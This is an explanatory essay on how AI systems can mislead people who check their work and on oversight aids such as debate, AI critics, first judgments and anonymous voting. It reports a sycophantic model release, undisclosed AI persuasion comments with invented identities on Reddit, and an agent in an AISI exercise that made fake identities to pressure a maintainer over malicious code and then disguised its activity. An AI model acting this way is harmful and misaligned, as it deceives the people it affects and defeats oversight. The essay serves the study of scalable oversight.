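Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It released the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

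The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so we can't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also didn't publish how many testers had doubts, or how often such testers object to models that turn out to be fine. Without the second figure, we can't tell whether giving testers a veto would prevent many bad releases or mostly delay good ones.

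A hospital could make the same mistake if it treated a pharmacist's vague unease as one vote among many. It could instead ask her what would have to be true for her unease to be justified, and then test whether it is true. At OpenAI, a test for sycophancy might have turned the experts' impression into evidence others could examine.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any commenter who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

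The researchers' draft compared three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. Personalised comments also used details such as age, gender and political views, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The reported success rates were about 17% for generic comments, 18% for personalised ones and 9% for the third kind, compared with about 3% for people.

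The human figure came from ordinary activity on the forum, not from people randomly assigned to the same posts. Human commenters may have picked different posts, arrived later or written a quick remark without trying to change anyone's mind. The researchers also left out posts that the original posters later deleted. These differences could account for some of the gap, but the draft can't show how much. The one-point difference between generic and personalised comments is not good evidence that personal details helped.

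Some comments used false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Readers may have given the comments more authority because of these invented backgrounds. The experiment had no condition that made the same arguments without the invented experience, so it couldn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the false testimony.

A delta also shows that one person changed their mind, not that a group accepted something false. The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns about AI authorship, but some users may have suspected it without saying so.

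The people in the experiment had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. According to the university, its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the committee could not enforce this advice. The team then introduced personalisation without consulting the committee again. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review.

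The moderators, who were responsible for protecting the forum, reviewed none of this in advance. A similar experiment could have recruited willing participants, told them that some commenters might be AI systems and explained the details afterwards. The warning would have made participants more suspicious than usual, but this design would also have allowed random assignment and a proper comparison with humans.

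### Pressure on software maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software decide which changes enter programs that other people rely on. Their work resembles that of the hospital's checkers because they have to judge code from contributors they may never have met.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, reported that somebody had hidden a back door in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for about two years and gained the power to release new versions. During that time, in 2022, several apparent users complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. The maintainer replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health had limited what he could do.

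Those users had little visible history elsewhere, so many people who studied the case suspect that they belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, though nobody has publicly proved it. We also can't tell how much their complaints influenced the maintainer, who had other good reasons to accept help from a productive contributor. The public record contains no sign that an AI was involved. The case shows that someone can win trust through a long record of good work and later abuse it, and that apparent demand from several users can accompany such an attempt.

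In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to make the change appear to have support and to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

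Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its assigned task, and errors in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI couldn't be sure when the agent understood that the people were real.

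Later tests addressed part of that uncertainty. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports findings that AISI and Anthropic published in October 2026. Mythos 5 often continued even after it was told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test, though its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic restarted the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the repetitions, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. These figures don't measure how often the models would reach that point.

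One maintainer's refusal shows that invented support doesn't always work, but not how often it fails. The conformity experiments tested whether people gave way to a majority, whereas in this incident an AI tried to create one without being told to. A larger group of maintainers might have been safer if they had tested the code separately, or less safe if each had assumed that the apparent supporters had already tested it.

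AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so the alarm came from its general security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers. Freund found the xz back door by investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower, not by reviewing the contributor's changes. In both cases, evidence from outside the approval process helped expose what happened.

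Attempts that leave no such evidence rarely enter the public record. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts to mislead maintainers succeed. If people discover half of the failures but only 1 in 20 of the successes, the record will contain 40 failures and one success, an apparent success rate of about 2% instead of the real 20%. AISI is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. It has transcripts of what its agents did, but a maintainer contacted by several helpful strangers usually has only their messages.

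## Trials of arrangements meant to protect checkers

A maintainer who relies only on a contributor's messages sees one side of the case. Debate is meant to supply the other side by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. This mainly protects against persuasion by omission, since if one AI left simultaneous edits out of its report, its opponent would have a reason to mention them. Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

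### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first trials with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a long text to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about it. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments, but they were more accurate with extracts that a person had picked out. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments.

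Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most of them university debaters, take turns arguing and judging. The debaters could read a science fiction story and quote from it, and the software marked which quotations were real. The judge saw only the debate, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single expert, who was assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers added the single-expert condition partway through the project, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

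A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. This may partly explain why the shorter debates had failed.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a single AI. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer model and picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single AI, and 60% with no help.

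Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. In the hospital's case, a test log that neither AI can edit might serve the same purpose.

### Debates about disputed or unfamiliar facts

Judges had no opinion about the stories in advance, but people often have views about real claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims first alone and then after questioning either two opposing AIs or one. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single AI left it at about 60%. Debate's advantage over a single AI was 15 points among people with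 mainstream beliefs and 5 points among sceptics, though the result for sceptics could be chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single AI, and then chose again. After a debate, 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer gave it up, and 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it. After questioning a single AI, 18 of 41 gave up the right answer and 16 of 39 corrected a wrong one. People also became much more confident after questioning the single AI, but no more accurate.

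| What people judged, and who argued | Accuracy without help or beforehand | After one side's case | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, human debaters (2023) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Short stories, GPT-4 (2023) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Short stories, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o (2025) | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 51% before one side's case, 41% before a debate | 49% | 58% |

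The last row suggests that debate moves people in the right direction, but 58% is not much better than guessing. With 92 people in one condition and 80 in the other, the gap between 58% and 49% could also be due to chance. Participants couldn't look anything up, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, one AI pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had no way to check which AI was right.

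### The cost in rejected correct claims

In these trials, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the averages combine two very different situations. We can separate them for the COVID-19 claims using figures from Rahman and colleagues. People ended up accepting the single AI's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong and rejecting it 16% of the time when it was right. After a debate, they were wrong 30% of the time. Because they had to choose between "true" and "false", each mistake meant both accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Compared with a single AI, debate therefore halved false acceptance but nearly doubled the rejection of correct answers.

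Judges' rejections of honest experts rose less when the debaters were human. The overall accuracy implies that judges rejected honest single experts about 12% of the time, while dishonest ones deceived them 40% of the time. After a debate, both figures were 16%.

Whether debate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI would otherwise argue for something false. At the rates for COVID-19 claims, people would be more accurate with a single AI than with a debate if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. At the rates for human debaters, it would have to be right more than about 86% of the time. These estimates assume that people would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. A hospital that feared a wrong dose much more than a delayed release might still prefer debate above those thresholds.

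Judges can also decline to decide when they are unsure. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% but left only 65% of the questions with a verdict. For every 100 questions, this removed about 8 wrong verdicts and about 27 right ones. Confidence predicted accuracy less well in Carro and colleagues' trial, where even verdicts with at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time.

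### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest debater can expose only the flaws it can locate. Suppose the hospital's AI argues that its program is safe because each of 1,000 steps is safe, and exactly one of those claims is false. The opposing AI may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong without being able to tell which step fails. The AI that built the argument may not know either, so questioning it wouldn't help. Similarly, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime, although nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) analyses this difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem.

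The judge has no obvious way to handle this. If the judge accepts an argument until the opponent names the faulty step, the dishonest AI wins. But if the opponent can win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere, the opponent can defeat any long argument, including a sound one. Checking one step at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the fault.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be right, rather than name the false one. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. The argument then fails to establish its conclusion. To defend it, the first AI would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, which is difficult if it can't tell which step is false. However, small doubts also add up against sound arguments, so the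 proof assumes that true claims have arguments that can survive slight uncertainty about each step. The proof is a mathematical result about idealised debaters and doesn't show that people could judge such a debate.

Undetectable flaws may be rare in practice. Of the mistaken verdicts that followed human debates, Michael and colleagues classified only 4%, or about one case, as involving a confusing debate. But their debaters could read the whole story, while two AIs arguing about a large program might not be able to check every interaction between its parts. The researchers also accept that a cleverer dishonest debater might have found strategies that theirs missed.

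### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work rather than arguing for an answer, and the checker decides which faults are real. This could help when fluent writing or a long list of passed tests hides an omission. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested the idea on code with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. People's reviews covered the problems in the code much more completely when a critic helped them.

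The critics also reported problems that didn't exist, and complained about trivial ones, far more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT made fewer of these mistakes than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more complete. The developers could adjust how many problems the critic listed without retraining it, but longer lists tended to contain more invented problems.

These results concern the quality of reviews, so we can't tell from them how many faulty programs people would have approved or how many sound ones they would have rejected. If every objection from a critic blocked a release, false alarms would stop sound programs, just as mistaken vetoes do. The programmer could prevent much of that by trying to reproduce each fault first. The pharmacist couldn't do that for a fault in the code, so an invented fault might persuade her as easily as an invented reassurance.

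Each team in this trial paired one person with a critic. In a group, all three checkers might rely on the same critic and miss whatever it missed, which is a particular risk if the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the program.

### Warnings, training and first judgments

Warnings are easy to give, but they didn't remove the persuasive effect in either trial described earlier, one with an AI arguing against conspiracy theories and one with political advertisements matched to people's personalities. Both trials tested individuals and measured persuasion, so neither shows how often people accept false claims or how many true claims a warning would make them reject.

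The effect of training is harder to assess, because neither trial that trained its judges compared them with untrained ones. Khan and colleagues' judges practised for weeks, and the researchers kept only 21 of the original 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, and the two best judges got all of their 36 human debates right. The judges' mistakes suggest that training should cover when to end a debate. Some judges stopped after one round, and others stopped as soon as they changed their minds, before either debater could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, but they didn't test this.

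Another option is to ask checkers for a judgment before the AI presents its case. They then have an opinion that the AI's argument hasn't influenced, which should help against persuasion and false reports of agreement. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both collected first judgments, but in every condition, so their trials can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

The trials show that a first judgment is weak protection by itself. In 140 sessions on COVID-19 claims, a person began with the right answer and then heard a single AI argue against it, and in 71 of them the person abandoned that answer. First judgments also did not make people too stubborn to learn, since those who began with the wrong answer accepted a correct AI's argument in 75% of sessions.

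People were more likely to keep a correct first answer after a debate than after hearing a single AI, especially if they were unsure of it. Among those who started with the right answer but were no more than 40% confident in it, 41% gave it up after hearing a single AI, compared with 12% after a debate.

A record of first judgments would also help the hospital see what the AI's report had changed. If all three checkers thought the program was unsafe after reading the code but approved it after reading the report, the hospital could ask which fact had changed their minds and test it. The drawback is that the checkers would first have to study the code without the report's explanations, some of which might be true and useful.

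### Discussion and anonymous rounds

Nearly all the judges so far decided alone, but Carro and colleagues also tested groups. After reading a debate and judging it alone, 127 people discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak, and then judged it again. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. The members of each group had presumably read the same debate, so they would have had few new facts to share.

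The researchers also took the answers 216 people gave before any discussion and sorted them into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 62.5% of these groups, up from 43% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups. The paper concludes that voting produced the largest gains, but this compares group verdicts with those of individuals who had taken part in a discussion. A fairer test would compare majority votes taken before and after discussion.

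The Delphi method is a compromise between voting alone and talking freely. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s for forecasting. Each member privately gives a judgment and reasons. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and they judge again, often several times. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague openly, so members are under less pressure to agree just to fit in. An independent organiser's summary would also replace any false report from the AI about what the others think.

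People can still follow an anonymous majority because it seems well informed. The students in Zurich saw one another's estimates over five rounds, somewhat as in a Delphi process but without reasons, and their estimates converged without reliably becoming more accurate. Reasons might have helped if they included something the others could check. At the hospital, for example, the programmer could attach instructions for reproducing the wrong dose. But the Zurich students made numerical estimates and no AI argued for an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a Delphi group would change the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

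### Protections that conflict

Checkers can most easily discover that an AI has told them different things by talking to each other. But discussion also lets one person's mistake spread, and three approvals may then give little more assurance than one. Discussion may also fail to bring out the important facts. Facilitators got groups to share more of them, but improved decisions in only one of the two trials.

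Secret first votes keep the checkers' verdicts independent, but they also prevent a checker who finds a fault from showing it to the other two. Those two may then outvote that checker, although a demonstration could have convinced them. The hospital could follow the secret vote with a discussion and a final vote, but the checker would still have to wait for the first vote to close before sharing the refutation.

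That order also lets the AI's private messages influence the first vote. If the AI has led each checker to leave the weights for someone else to examine, all three may approve. The discussion might reveal this afterwards, but the hospital will already have wasted the round meant to give it three independent examinations. It would be better for the checkers to begin by showing each other everything the AI has told them, without saying what they think of it, so that they can spot contradictions.

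Debate has a similar trade-off. A single public debate prevents the AIs from telling different checkers different things, but all the checkers see the same evidence, so one misleading argument can fool them all. Separate debates would vary the evidence, but what the AIs told each checker would be private again unless the checkers later exchanged transcripts.

The hospital could reduce the delay by letting any checker interrupt the secret round to report a fault. An interruption reveals how that checker is likely to vote, so the hospital might allow it only when the checker has a test the others can repeat. The programmer could then stop the release as soon as he had produced the wrong dose on two screens. The pharmacist, who has only a vague doubt, would have to keep it to herself until everyone had voted.
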